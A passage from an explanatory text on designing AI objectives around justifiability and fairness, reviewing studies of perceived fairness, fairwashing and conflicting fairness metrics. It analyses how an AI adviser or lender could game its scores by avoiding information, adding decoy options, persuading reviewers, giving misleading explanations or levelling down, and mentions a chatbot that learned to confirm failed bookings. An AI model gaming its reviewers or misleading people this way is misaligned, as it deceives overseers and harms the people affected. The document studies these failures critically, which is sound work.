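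An adviser can avoid a penalty by not gathering information as well as by hiding it. Suppose a free report would show whether the gamble's chance of winning is 0.9 or 0.7, which are equally likely, and the reviewer deducts 500 only when an adviser risks a sure sum despite a written estimate of the danger. If the adviser reads the report, it gambles when the chance is 0.9, for an expected score of 3,600 − 500 = 3,100, and otherwise takes the sure 3,000. Its score averages 3,050, although Ana gets 3,300 on average. If it doesn't read the report, it always gambles, and its score and Ana's payout both average 3,200. Not reading the report therefore raises the adviser's average score by 150 and lowers Ana's average payout by 100.

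Van de Calseyde and colleagues warn of a similar problem in people, who may protect themselves from doubt and regret by avoiding conflicting information after a decision. The usual remedy is to judge the adviser on what it could reasonably have found out, so an unopened report counts against it. But then someone has to decide how much searching is reasonable, and the adviser may know better than the reviewer what there was to find.

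The adviser could also change the list of options. As with forgone outcomes, it could let the sure offer expire and then gamble, since there would no longer be a sure sum to risk. A designer can prevent this by requiring a justification for letting the offer lapse as well. Adding options is harder to police. The adviser could present the gamble it recommends next to a worse one, such as a 0.7 chance of the same 4,000, and truthfully point out that the first is better in every way that matters. In the decoy experiment, 52 of the 53 students who mentioned such a comparison in their essays had chosen the option it favoured, compared with about half of the others. They wrote the essays after choosing, so some may have been explaining a choice they had made for other reasons. A reviewer reading the adviser's explanation would also have difficulty telling whether it gives the real reason for the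 choice.

Finally, the adviser can try to persuade the reviewer that a bad reason is a good one. If it can talk the reviewer out of the 500 deduction more than 60% of the time, the gamble scores above 3,000 and the adviser takes it. A mistaken approval doesn't make the decision justifiable, because justifiability is defined by what a member of the audience would conclude by applying the standard correctly. But the adviser's score depends on the verdict the reviewer actually gives.

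## What makes a decision seem fair

Perceived fairness is how fair someone judges a decision, or the system behind it, to be. Most people's judgements about fairness depend on what they see and hear, as a reviewer's verdict on an adviser does. As with felt regret, a system can change perceived fairness without changing the decision, as the household assistant did by staging a coin toss for Abbie and Ben. How easily real systems could do the same depends on what people respond to when they call something fair.

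### The parts of perceived fairness

Psychologists usually divide perceived fairness into three parts, described in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026). Distributive fairness concerns whether outcomes follow an accepted norm, such as equal shares or shares that match contributions or needs. Procedural fairness concerns whether the process was transparent, consistent and impartial. Interactional fairness concerns whether the people affected were treated respectfully and given an adequate explanation. Abbie might accept that only one child can have the treat and that the toss was honest, yet still resent that nobody told her what the toss was for.

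Researchers measure each part with its own questions. In a workplace questionnaire published by the psychologist Jason Colquitt in 2001, people rate on a five-point scale how much an outcome reflects their effort (distributive fairness) and how much they could express their views during the procedure (procedural fairness). The questionnaire splits interactional fairness into how polite the person in charge was and how reasonable their explanations were. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) uses "informational fairness" to mean the belief that one has received enough information about how a decision was made.

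Studies of algorithms often measure perceived fairness with a single question. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), people rated an algorithm's fairness from 0 ("not fair at all") to 6 ("very fair"). Such a rating could reflect any of the parts of perceived fairness.

People can answer some of these questions more reliably than others. A rejected applicant can tell whether her letter was polite, but seldom whether the procedure was consistent, because that would require seeing how it treated the other applicants.

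### Do people's judgements match a formal criterion?

Computer scientists have proposed many formal fairness criteria, most of which compare a statistic, such as the acceptance or error rate, across groups. A system generally can't meet all of them at once, so some researchers have asked the public which one to use.

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed each participant up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms. For each pair, participants saw both algorithms' predictions for the same ten people, along with the truth about each person, and chose the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory. A program picked the pairs that would best reveal which of four criteria the participant was following. Of 100 people who judged predictions of crime, 80 answered in line with demographic parity, which requires an equal share of positive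 predictions in each group. So did 73 of 100 people who judged predictions of skin cancer. No other criterion matched more than 4% of participants in either case.

This result is surprising because demographic parity ignores whether predictions are correct. But the two algorithms in each pair always had the same overall accuracy, so nobody had to give up accuracy to get parity. In a separate survey, people chose among three algorithms, ranging from one with 94% accuracy and a ten-point gap between men and women to one with 86% accuracy and no gap. They put more weight on accuracy when the stakes were high.

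Merit mattered more in a study of loans. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked 200 people to rate the fairness of three ways to divide $50,000 between two loan applicants, from 1 to 9. If the applicants repay 70% and 40% of their loans, a split in proportion to those rates gives them about $31,800 and $18,200. Participants rated the proportional split fairer than an equal one for all four pairs of repayment rates. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, except when the rates were very far apart.

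A second experiment, with 1,800 people, added the applicants' race. The proportional split was still the most popular. But when the repayment rates were far apart, people rated giving everything to the better applicant as fairer than an equal split only if the better applicant was black. The sums and repayment rates had not changed. Under all three formal definitions that Saxena and colleagues were testing, race is irrelevant once the repayment rates are known, but it evidently affected the participants' judgments.

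Judgements of fairness also depend on what people take as the starting point. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) described an imaginary system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on Race B was right 78% of the time. Participants then rated three final systems, with accuracies of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for A and 78% for B.

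When the separate models performed equally well, or the question didn't give their performance, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. This is odd, because 88% for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models' accuracies as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that 88% for both was achievable. The gap-keeping system's lead over that option was often not statistically significant, and the preference for keeping the gap was weaker when the group with the better results also had far more training data. Only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey passed all the checks, and most had a technical background, so other people might judge differently.

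People with different politics and backgrounds can also disagree about the same system. Lima and colleagues gave 1,193 people in the United States a description of an algorithm that helps with hiring or bail decisions. The algorithm either treated similar people equally whatever their group, favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination (the "affirmative" version), or favoured groups that had historically been privileged. On average, people rated equal treatment as fairest in both settings. More liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm more. For bail, non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm as fairer than white participants did.

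Part of this disagreement may be about facts. The descriptions never named the groups, so participants had to supply their own. More liberal participants were more likely to list racial minorities as marginalised, and in the bail study white participants were less likely to. Telling participants that the field had a history of injustice made no significant difference to their ratings. An algorithm trained on average fairness ratings would therefore partly reflect who answered and what they believed about society.

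### The same decisions with a different explanation

Repayment rates, race and training data might all be relevant to whether a decision is fair. But people's fairness ratings can also change when they merely see a different account of the same pattern of decisions.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 350 people who used an AI's predictions to help them judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. In each round of ten applicants, the AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay, so the women's acceptance rate was always two thirds of the men's. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact about an applicant had counted for or against that person.

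In one version, the profiles listed each applicant's gender. In the other, they listed the applicant's university instead, and the AI marked down applicants from women's colleges. The chart lowered ratings of the AI's fairness when it showed that gender influenced the decisions. It had no significant effect when it showed the influence of universities, although the AI was equally biased against women in both versions.

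Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the AI had failed a standard test of equal treatment, and told some of them which colleges mainly admitted women. The results show that people's ratings of the AI and the equality of their own decisions can change independently.

| What changed | Perceived fairness of the AI | Equality of participants' own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Chart added, gender listed | Fell | Fell |
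| Chart added, university listed | No significant change | Fell |
| Failed test and women's colleges disclosed, without a chart | Fell | No significant change |
| Failed test disclosed, with a chart and gender listed | No significant change | Rose |

In the first row, people noticed that the AI was unfair to women and then accepted fewer women themselves. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart may have helped them rationalise the AI's predictions. A lender that used the ratings to check whether its staff were treating women equally would have missed the problem in the second row and the improvement in the last.

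Goyal and colleagues describe work by Dodge and others in which people saw a system as fairer after reading how each feature influenced its decisions, while comparisons with similar cases helped them notice unequal treatment. However, in an experiment that Rasel and colleagues summarise, fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on which of five styles of explanation people read.

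### Fairwashing

A company can exploit this. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title word to mean promoting a false impression that a company's models are fair. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her demographic group. The honest explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to another group. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that the lender could instead tell her she would have got it with twice the income. She would then have no reason to contest the decision.

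The same trick works for a whole model. Many companies explain a complicated model with a simpler one that makes mostly the same decisions, such as a short list of rules. Several simple models may fit about equally well, and the company can pick the one that looks fairest. Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program, LaundryML, that automates this search. It penalizes each list of rules for decisions that differ from the real model's, for unequal treatment of groups and for length, then looks for the lists with the lowest total penalties.

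An explanation can easily make a model look fairer than it is while matching nearly all of its decisions. Suppose a model accepts 40 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A list of rules offered as an explanation of the model might accept 36 of the men and 30 of the women, a gap of only 6 points. The rules could disagree with the model about just seven people, four men and three women, so they would match 96.5% of its decisions but hide more than half of the gap.

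LaundryML did nearly as well on real census data. The original model predicted who had a high income, and its rate of high-income predictions differed by 13 points between men and women. LaundryML found a list of rules that matched 91% of the model's decisions with a gap of 5.8 points. It did worse with a model that predicted reoffending, where rules that cut the gap from 17 points to 8 matched only 75% of decisions. Explaining one decision at a time was easier. The income model had rejected 2,634 women whose closest comparison group showed unequal treatment, and for each of them LaundryML found rules that gave the same answer with no gap in that group.

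Auditors can't reliably catch a misleading explanation by checking whether it matches a model's decisions less well for new people. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues tested this on four datasets in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021). They built explanations that were less than half as unfair as the models but still matched at least 81% of the models' decisions on the hardest dataset and 96% on the easiest. The explanations matched about as well for people whose data the researchers had not used to build them, and even for other models trained on the same task.

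Neither of these studies tested whether people believe such explanations. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 experts in the relevant field were asked whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. The model used race and gender. People who saw how it really worked, or saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender, were unwilling to trust it. Two misleading explanations led people to trust it.

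In all of this work, someone set out to mislead, but a system trained to earn high fairness ratings could learn to mislead without anyone intending it, as happened with the chatbot that learned to confirm failed bookings.

### Can explanations make decisions fairer?

Explanations can also warn people about bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people each made parole decisions under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. Black and white candidates had identical sets of criminal records, as did men and women. The AI's recommendations were equally reliable for every group.

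For each participant, the researchers measured several gaps between groups, including the gap in how often the participant's decisions were right. The gaps were smallest with the chart. Most of the significant improvements were over people deciding alone, and the researchers call the gain over unexplained recommendations marginal. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, and participants found the version with the chart harder to use.

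The comparison has a serious weakness because participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance tends to produce larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Over 8 decisions, four about each group, someone who treats both groups identically and is right 60% of the time would still show an accuracy gap of about 27 points on average.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
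|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from luck alone (points) | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand showed no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the last row, which could account for the whole improvement in accuracy gaps. It is also unclear how the chart would have helped, since a random number generator produced the bias it displayed. They were right to measure what people decided instead of how fair the process seemed to them, but a convincing test would give every condition the same number of decisions.

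### What a fairness rating is evidence of

A fairness rating is good evidence of what someone believes about a decision and which norms they apply to it. Designers can also learn from it that people may reject a system, or that a formal criterion leaves out something people care about. It is evidence about the decision itself only as far as the person knows what happened, and the system often controls what they know.

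Suppose a lender's system has a score equal to its profit plus ten times its average fairness rating, which ranges from 0 to 6. The system can accept men and women at unequal rates or give up some profit to make the rates equal.

| What the system does | Profit | Fairness rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rates, honest explanation | 100 | 2 | 120 |
| Equal rates, honest explanation | 90 | 4 | 130 |
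| Unequal rates, misleading explanation | 100 | 4 | 140 |

The rating leads the system to equalise the rates if it has to be honest, but the system keeps them unequal if it can mislead applicants. Giving fairness more weight doesn't help, because the misleading explanation earns the same rating as real equality, so keeping the rates unequal scores 10 points higher at any weight. Equal rates score higher only if applicants are likely enough to see through the explanation. If those who see through it give a rating of 0, they would have to make up more than a quarter of applicants.

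Lindermayr and colleagues propose that a fair system should pass two tests, a formal check of the system and an assessment by the people its decisions affect. Their framework is at an early stage and has not been tested. If the formal check were a requirement instead of being added to the rating, it would rule out the lender's unequal rates however well the system explained them. The system could still raise its ratings by choosing which true facts to show. In the cancer study, people preferred equal accuracy until they saw how the separate models had performed, so a developer whose system was less accurate for one race would have good reason to show people those results.

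## Fairness measured by who gets what

The lender in the last example raised its score with a misleading explanation, because applicants could rate only what they saw. This wouldn't work with an allocation metric, which measures fairness by who receives what rather than by how fair people think it is. If a lender approves men more often than women, explaining its decisions better doesn't change the gap. But there are many allocation metrics, they often conflict, and a system can satisfy most of them without treating anyone better.

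### Five metrics

Suppose people from two groups, A and B, apply for loans. Let G be an applicant's group, let D = 1 if she gets a loan, and let Y = 1 if she is qualified, meaning that she would repay it. P(D = 1 | G = A) is then the share of A's applicants who get a loan. Three common metrics compare the groups:

- Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
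- Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate among qualified applicants: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Calibration applies to a score S, such as an estimated chance of repayment. Among applicants with the same score, the same share must be qualified in each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every s. A stricter version also requires that share to equal the score, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 are qualified.

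Two others compare individuals:

- Envy-freeness requires that nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. If person i values a share x at uᵢ(x), then uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xⱼ) for every other person j.
- An inequality-averse utility subtracts something from each person's payoff for having less than others and, usually, a smaller amount for having more. In the version that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, the formula for two people is Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0), where β is no larger than α. With more people, the formula averages the gaps over everyone else.

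Fehr and Schmidt wanted to describe how much people mind inequality. But their formula, like Bell's formula for regret, takes only amounts as inputs, so a system can compute it once a designer has fixed α and β. Envy-freeness depends more on people's minds because it tests their preferences, though not whether they feel envious. A household assistant could therefore pass the test by persuading Abbie that she doesn't like the treat.

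### One set of loans

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in A and 20 in B, and the lender can make 70 loans. It could lend to all the qualified applicants and no one else, or it could make 35 loans in each group, choosing qualified applicants first.

| | Lend to the qualified | Lend 35 to each group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | A 50%, B 20% | A 35%, B 35% |
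| Qualified applicants who get a loan | A 100%, B 100% | A 70%, B 100% |
| Loans that go to qualified applicants | A 100%, B 100% | A 100%, B 57% |

Lending to the qualified satisfies equal opportunity but leaves a parity gap of 30 percentage points. Making 35 loans in each group closes that gap, but 15 qualified people in A go without a loan while 15 unqualified people in B get one. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey of such metrics, says more generally that if a lender can already predict perfectly and the groups differ in how many people are qualified, imposing parity makes its decisions worse.

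The metrics for individuals don't help us choose between the plans. If every applicant wants a loan, neither plan is envy-free. If we count each loan as a payoff of 1, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives both plans the same total, because each leaves 70 people with a loan and 130 without.

### Why the metrics conflict

Lending to qualified people satisfied both equal opportunity and calibration only because we assumed that the lender could identify them without error. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that strict calibration and two balance conditions can rarely be met together. The balance conditions require that qualified people have the same average score in each group, and that unqualified people also have the same average score in each group.

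The loan numbers show why these conditions conflict. Let x be the average score of qualified applicants and y the average score of unqualified ones, which balance requires to be the same in A and B. Under calibration, the scores in each group must add up to the number of qualified people in it. This gives

50x + 50y = 50 for group A, and 20x + 80y = 20 for group B.

The first equation simplifies to x + y = 1 and the second to x + 4y = 1, so x = 1 and y = 0. Every qualified applicant must score 1 and every unqualified applicant 0, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if both groups have the same share of qualified people. A lender could then satisfy them by giving everyone the same score, though the scores would not help it choose among applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it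 is close to one of these two exceptions.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, V the share of its loans that go to qualified people, and T the share of its qualified people who get a loan. The share of unqualified people who get a loan, called the false positive rate, must then be

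p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T.

Suppose the lender makes some mistakes, so that V and T are both 80% in each group. The formula gives a false positive rate of 20% in A and 5% in B. The lender approves 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people in A, and 16 qualified and 4 unqualified people in B, which again makes 70 loans. An unqualified applicant is four times as likely to get a loan in A as in B, even though the lender approves the same share of qualified people in both groups and the same share of the people it approves are qualified. With V and T equal across groups, the false positive rates can match only if p is also equal or the lender never approves an unqualified person.

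This settles part of a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. At those rates, if a tool's high-risk ratings are equally accurate for both races and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Both sides could therefore be right about the numbers. They disagreed about which number has to be equal for the tool to be fair, a question the formula doesn't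 resolve.

### Satisfying a metric without changing who benefits

A lender whose objective penalizes the parity gap can close it without changing who gets a loan or influencing anyone's opinion of its fairness. Suppose it keeps lending to the 50 qualified people in A and the 20 in B, but deters 60 of B's unqualified members from applying, perhaps with a longer form or a fee. B now has 40 applicants and 20 loans, so its approval rate is 50%, the same as A's, and the gap has fallen from 30 points to zero.

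*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a harsher version, in which a lender shows people with lower credit scores a hostile advertisement instead of a reasonable one. If most of a minority has lower scores but most of the majority doesn't, the lender loses nearly all of its minority customers and few others. Equal opportunity doesn't prevent this. If the advertisement drives away 10 of B's 20 qualified people, the lender can approve the remaining 10 and report that it approved every qualified applicant. A designer could measure approval rates among everyone who might have applied, but someone would have to decide who counts as a potential applicant.

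A lender can also achieve parity by filling its quota with unqualified people. If it chooses its 35 borrowers in B at random, only 7 of them, on average, will be qualified. The other 28 will probably default, which will look like evidence against lending to B in future. Dwork and colleagues mention a similar practice in hiring, where some firms whose interview numbers are subject to audits invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. Checking for equal opportunity would reveal the random choice, because the lender would be lending to 70% of the qualified people in A and only 35% in B.

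A lender can also show parity by redrawing the groups. Suppose half of each group lives in the north and half in the south, with the qualified people evenly spread. If the lender approves only qualified people, each region gets 25 + 10 = 35 loans for its 100 applicants. Reporting approval rates by region would then show perfect parity and leave out the 30-point gap between A and B.

Checking several categories separately isn't enough either. Suppose A and B each contain 50 men and 50 women, and the lender makes 35 loans to A's men and 35 to B's women. The approval rate is 35% for A, for B, for men and for women, yet no woman in A and no man in B gets a loan. A designer can also check combinations of categories, but with enough categories each combination contains only a few people, and chance alone will produce large gaps.

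*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) shows that calibration also has a loophole, using the example of a bank that wants to avoid black borrowers. The bank estimates risk from postcodes alone, although it knows more about each applicant. If everyone in A lives in one postcode and everyone in B lives in another, all of A scores 0.5 and all of B scores 0.2. Both scores are accurate for the postcode, so calibration holds. But if the bank requires a score of at least 0.4, it rejects all 20 of B's qualified applicants.

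### Making everyone equally badly off

The simplest way to close a gap is to take something away from the better-off group. If the lender cuts its loans in A from 50 to 20 and still makes 20 in B, both groups have an approval rate of 20%. Thirty qualified people in A lose their loans, and nobody in B gains anything. Philosophers call this levelling down and use it as an objection to theories that value equality alone. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the usual ways of enforcing group fairness have the same fault and create avoidable harm for everyone.

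The metrics for individuals can also reward levelling down. Suppose the treat is worth 1 to either child, α is 0.8 and β is 0.4. If Abbie gets the treat, her utility is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and Ben's is −0.8, so the total is −0.2. If the assistant throws the treat away, the total is 0. An assistant that maximises the total will therefore throw the treat away whenever α and β add up to more than 1. Throwing it away is also the only envy-free result if both children want it.

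*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes an order of priorities that rules this out. The decision-maker first discards any policy if another would make one group better off without making the other worse off, then picks the least unfair of the rest. This eliminates the plan with 20 loans in each group, because the original plan is better for A and no worse for B.

Which lending policies survive depends on what counts as a benefit. If a group's welfare is the number of its qualified people who get loans, the only policy that survives is lending to all 70 qualified applicants, with its 30-point gap. If welfare is the number of loans, any split of the 70 survives, and the rule picks 35 for each group. A designer who thinks loans harm people who can't repay them will choose the first definition, while one who thinks group B needs access to money will prefer the second.

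Reversing the order brings back levelling down. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) measures fairness both in actions, such as who gets a loan, and in outcomes, such as how borrowers fare. It looks for the best policy among those that no other policy beats on both kinds of fairness. In the loan case, this rules out a policy of lending to every qualified person, because lending to 20 qualified people in each group makes both gaps zero.

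### Decisions that make their own predictions true

Equal opportunity depends on who counts as qualified, and a system can sometimes influence that. A lender never observes whether someone it refused would have repaid, so it might use her later credit record to judge whether she was qualified. Suppose it refuses 10 of group B's 20 qualified applicants, all 10 of them business owners, and their businesses fail for lack of money. Judged by later credit records, only the 10 applicants who received loans now count as qualified, so the lender appears to have approved 100% of B's qualified applicants instead of 50%.

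Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, discuss a similar problem with prison sentences. Some people might reoffend only if a judge imprisons them. If an algorithm predicts that they will reoffend and the judge imprisons them because of it, the prediction comes true. They then count as people who did not qualify for release, so the algorithm can satisfy equal opportunity while treating them badly.

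Predictions can also mislead when nobody is trying to game them. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), describe a model that predicted lower mortality for pneumonia patients who had asthma. These patients did well because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had admitted only patients with high predicted risk, it would have denied people with asthma the treatment that had kept their mortality low. Swiss data on unemployed workers showed the opposite pattern. Workers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, though they stood to benefit most, and their poor results then seemed to confirm the prediction.

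Blandin and Kash propose two changes to the metrics. The first replaces the decision with its effect on the person's welfare, W. Demographic parity then requires the same share of each group to reach some minimum welfare τ: P(W ≥ τ | G = A) = P(W ≥ τ | G = B). The second counts a person as qualified if some available decision would have been good enough for both her and the decision-maker, whatever actually happened. The 10 business owners count as qualified because loans would have suited both them and the lender. The lender has therefore served 10 out of 20, or 50%, and the gap reappears.

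Measuring welfare also shows that making 35 loans in each group can treat the groups unequally. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to someone who repays it and −1 to someone who defaults, going without is worth 0, and the minimum welfare is 1. Then 35% of A reaches the minimum but only 20% of B does, a gap of 15 points despite perfect parity in loans. But the lender can close that gap by lending to only 20 qualified people in A, so measuring welfare still allows levelling down.

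It also depends on what would have happened under a different decision, which nobody can observe directly. As with forgone outcomes, someone has to estimate this, and a lender that supplies the estimates could classify the people it refused as hopeless cases. The designer must also define welfare in terms of facts such as income or solvency, because a lender that measures W by asking borrowers how satisfied they are can raise it by soothing them.

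### Fair chances or fair results

If these metrics are calculated only from who ends up with the treat, they score the mother's coin toss the same as an outright gift, because in both cases one child has it and the other doesn't. With the numbers above, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives −0.2 either way. A designer who scores only final holdings therefore leaves out whatever the mother wanted from the toss.

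An obvious repair is to score each child's chance of getting the treat. Before a fair toss, each child has a 50% chance and neither would prefer the other's, so the toss is envy-free in chances even though its result isn't. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, Ben had a chance if the coin could have landed the other way and he would have got the treat if it had. In *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation*, Stefánsson (2014) builds an ethical theory, Modal Consequentialism, that gives weight to such facts about what would have happened. He argues that it fits some firm moral intuitions better than classical utilitarianism does.

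Scoring this fact makes a staged toss score lower than an honest one. The household assistant earlier scored 10 if both children believed that a fair toss had decided who got the treat and 7 if they didn't, plus 1 if Ben got it. If the 10 points instead require that the coin really could have given the treat to either child, an honest toss still averages 10.5, while a staged toss in Ben's favour scores 8, however convincing it is.

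Equal chances aren't always fair, since one person may have a stronger claim than another. Broome's theory of fairness allows for this, and Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply it to algorithms in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. A person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she should have it, for example because of need or merit. When there isn't enough to satisfy every claim, a lottery gives the people who miss out a "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the good itself. A stronger claim should bring a higher chance, but a weaker claim should still bring some chance. On this view, it is unfair to always choose the top-ranked person, or to give everyone the same chance when some have stronger claims.

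Suppose a lender has one loan left for two applicants, whose chances of repaying are 90% and 60%, and suppose their claims to the loan are in the same proportion. A lottery weighted by those claims gives them a 60% and a 40% chance of getting the loan, but lowers the probability of repayment from 90% to 78%. The weaker applicant benefits more if she applies to several lenders. If five lenders each have one loan and all give it to the applicant more likely to repay, they all refuse her. If each holds its own lottery instead, the probability that all five refuse her is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

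Dwork and colleagues instead cap the difference between two applicants' chances at a measure of how different the applicants are for the purpose at hand. If the measure is the gap in repayment chances, 30 points here, the most unequal chances the lender can give them are 65% and 35%. The rule also prevents a lender from deliberately picking B's worst applicants, since similar people must have similar chances. But someone has to supply the measure, and Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of their approach.

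Critics of Broome similarly complain that nobody can calculate the strength of a claim. Jain and colleagues answer that every method of allocation has to measure something uncertain, and that this uncertainty is a reason to use lotteries. In one standard census dataset for predicting high and low incomes, 95% of people have recorded features that appear in both income classes. Always choosing the highest score treats such predictions as more certain than they are. This is a good argument against rigid rankings, but it doesn't determine which weights a designer should use.

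A system can also game a measure based on chances. The assistant could privately run a random number generator until it picks Ben, then announce only the last draw. Ben was certain to win even though every draw was random. To prevent this, the designer has to measure the chances as they stood before the first draw, or have someone else do the drawing. A lender could also hold a fair lottery among applicants it had already shortlisted for its own reasons.

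Fair chances can also produce results that few people would call fair. If the mother tosses a coin five days in a row, the same child gets all five treats one time in sixteen. An objective that scores only chances does not penalize this. Taking turns would give the children nearly equal shares, but each day one of them would have no chance of a treat. A designer who cares about both chances and results has to decide how much inequality in results to accept from a fair lottery.

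Even then, the objective leaves out much of what people mean by fairness. A lender that draws lots gives every applicant an equal chance but never reads their applications. It can also insult the people it refuses, or give them no reasons, without changing any of these scores.

### Can a fairness metric leave everyone worse off?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that popular fairness metrics often harm the people they are meant to protect. Their clearest example is screening for diabetes, where there are enough tests for everyone. Testing a patient is worthwhile if their risk is high enough that the expected benefit of early treatment outweighs the cost and inconvenience of the test. Following earlier medical research, they set that threshold at a risk of 1.5%. In survey data on about 15,000 American adults, 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans are above it.

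Demographic parity would require equal screening rates. A clinic could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. Nobody would benefit, because some Asian patients would miss a test they should have and some white patients would have one they don't need. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every pair of risk distributions, the policy that is best for patients violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

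Their second argument covers cases where people disagree about goals. A college's staff might want both well-prepared students and a diverse class but disagree about the balance. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) calls a policy "strongly Pareto dominated" if some feasible alternative is better by every utility function under consideration. In a simulation with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested five fairness definitions that depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Under each definition, the college could have admitted a class that was both more diverse and better prepared by dropping the fairness requirement. Two of the definitions allowed only policies that admit every applicant with the same probability.

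The general theorem behind this second result doesn't cover demographic parity or equal false positive rates. These criteria impose fewer constraints and can sometimes be met without making the college worse off on both goals.

Both arguments also depend on calculating a policy's value by multiplying each person's probability of a favourable decision by the value of that decision, and then averaging. As in the mother's case, such an average can never rank a lottery for a single kidney above giving it outright to one of two equally needy patients. Someone who thinks, like Bradley and Stefánsson, that an even chance of a good is worth more than half the good would reject that calculation. She may prefer a policy that is worse by every utility function on the list, because hers isn't on it. Jain and colleagues make the related point that claims "linger", meaning that a patient who doesn't get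 the kidney still had a claim to it, even if the calculation favoured someone else.

This reply works for kidneys, jobs and loans, where one person's gain is another's loss. It is much weaker for diabetes screening, because the clinic can test everyone who would benefit, and withholding a useful test from one patient doesn't satisfy anyone else's claim.

*Machine learning fairness notions* recommends demographic parity when records of who is qualified are unreliable or biased. Suppose B really has 50 qualified applicants, like A, but biased records list only 20 of them. Lending to everyone recorded as qualified then serves all of A's qualified applicants but only 40% of B's. Lending to 35 people in each group could serve 70% of the qualified applicants in both, if the lender can find those the records missed. Equal lending, which wasted 15 loans when the records were accurate, may therefore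 be the fairer plan here.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues want designers to weigh the consequences of each policy directly, and they accept that some people may value a fair process for its own sake or for the trust it creates. But weighing consequences requires agreement on what to aim for. Zezulka and Genin describe officials who disagree about job training. Some want to help the people at highest risk of long-term unemployment, and others want to spend the money where it does the most good. If a designer builds one side's goal into the predictions, the other side can't use them to argue its case. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to each person with and without the training, because both sides can use those predictions. In the Swiss data, giving priority to the workers at highest risk narrowed the gap between men and women without increasing long-term unemployment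 overall, so the two goals conflicted less than the two sides thought.

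## Judging by the preferences a person had before the AI acted

Designers can replace feelings with facts such as forgone payoffs, good reasons and shares of loans. Each of these leaves out something people care about, because the designer has to decide in advance which facts matter. Another approach leaves more of that decision to the person by scoring results from the pre-intervention standpoint, which is the preferences the person had before the AI began to influence them. The objective still depends on a state of mind, but the system can't change it because it is in the past.

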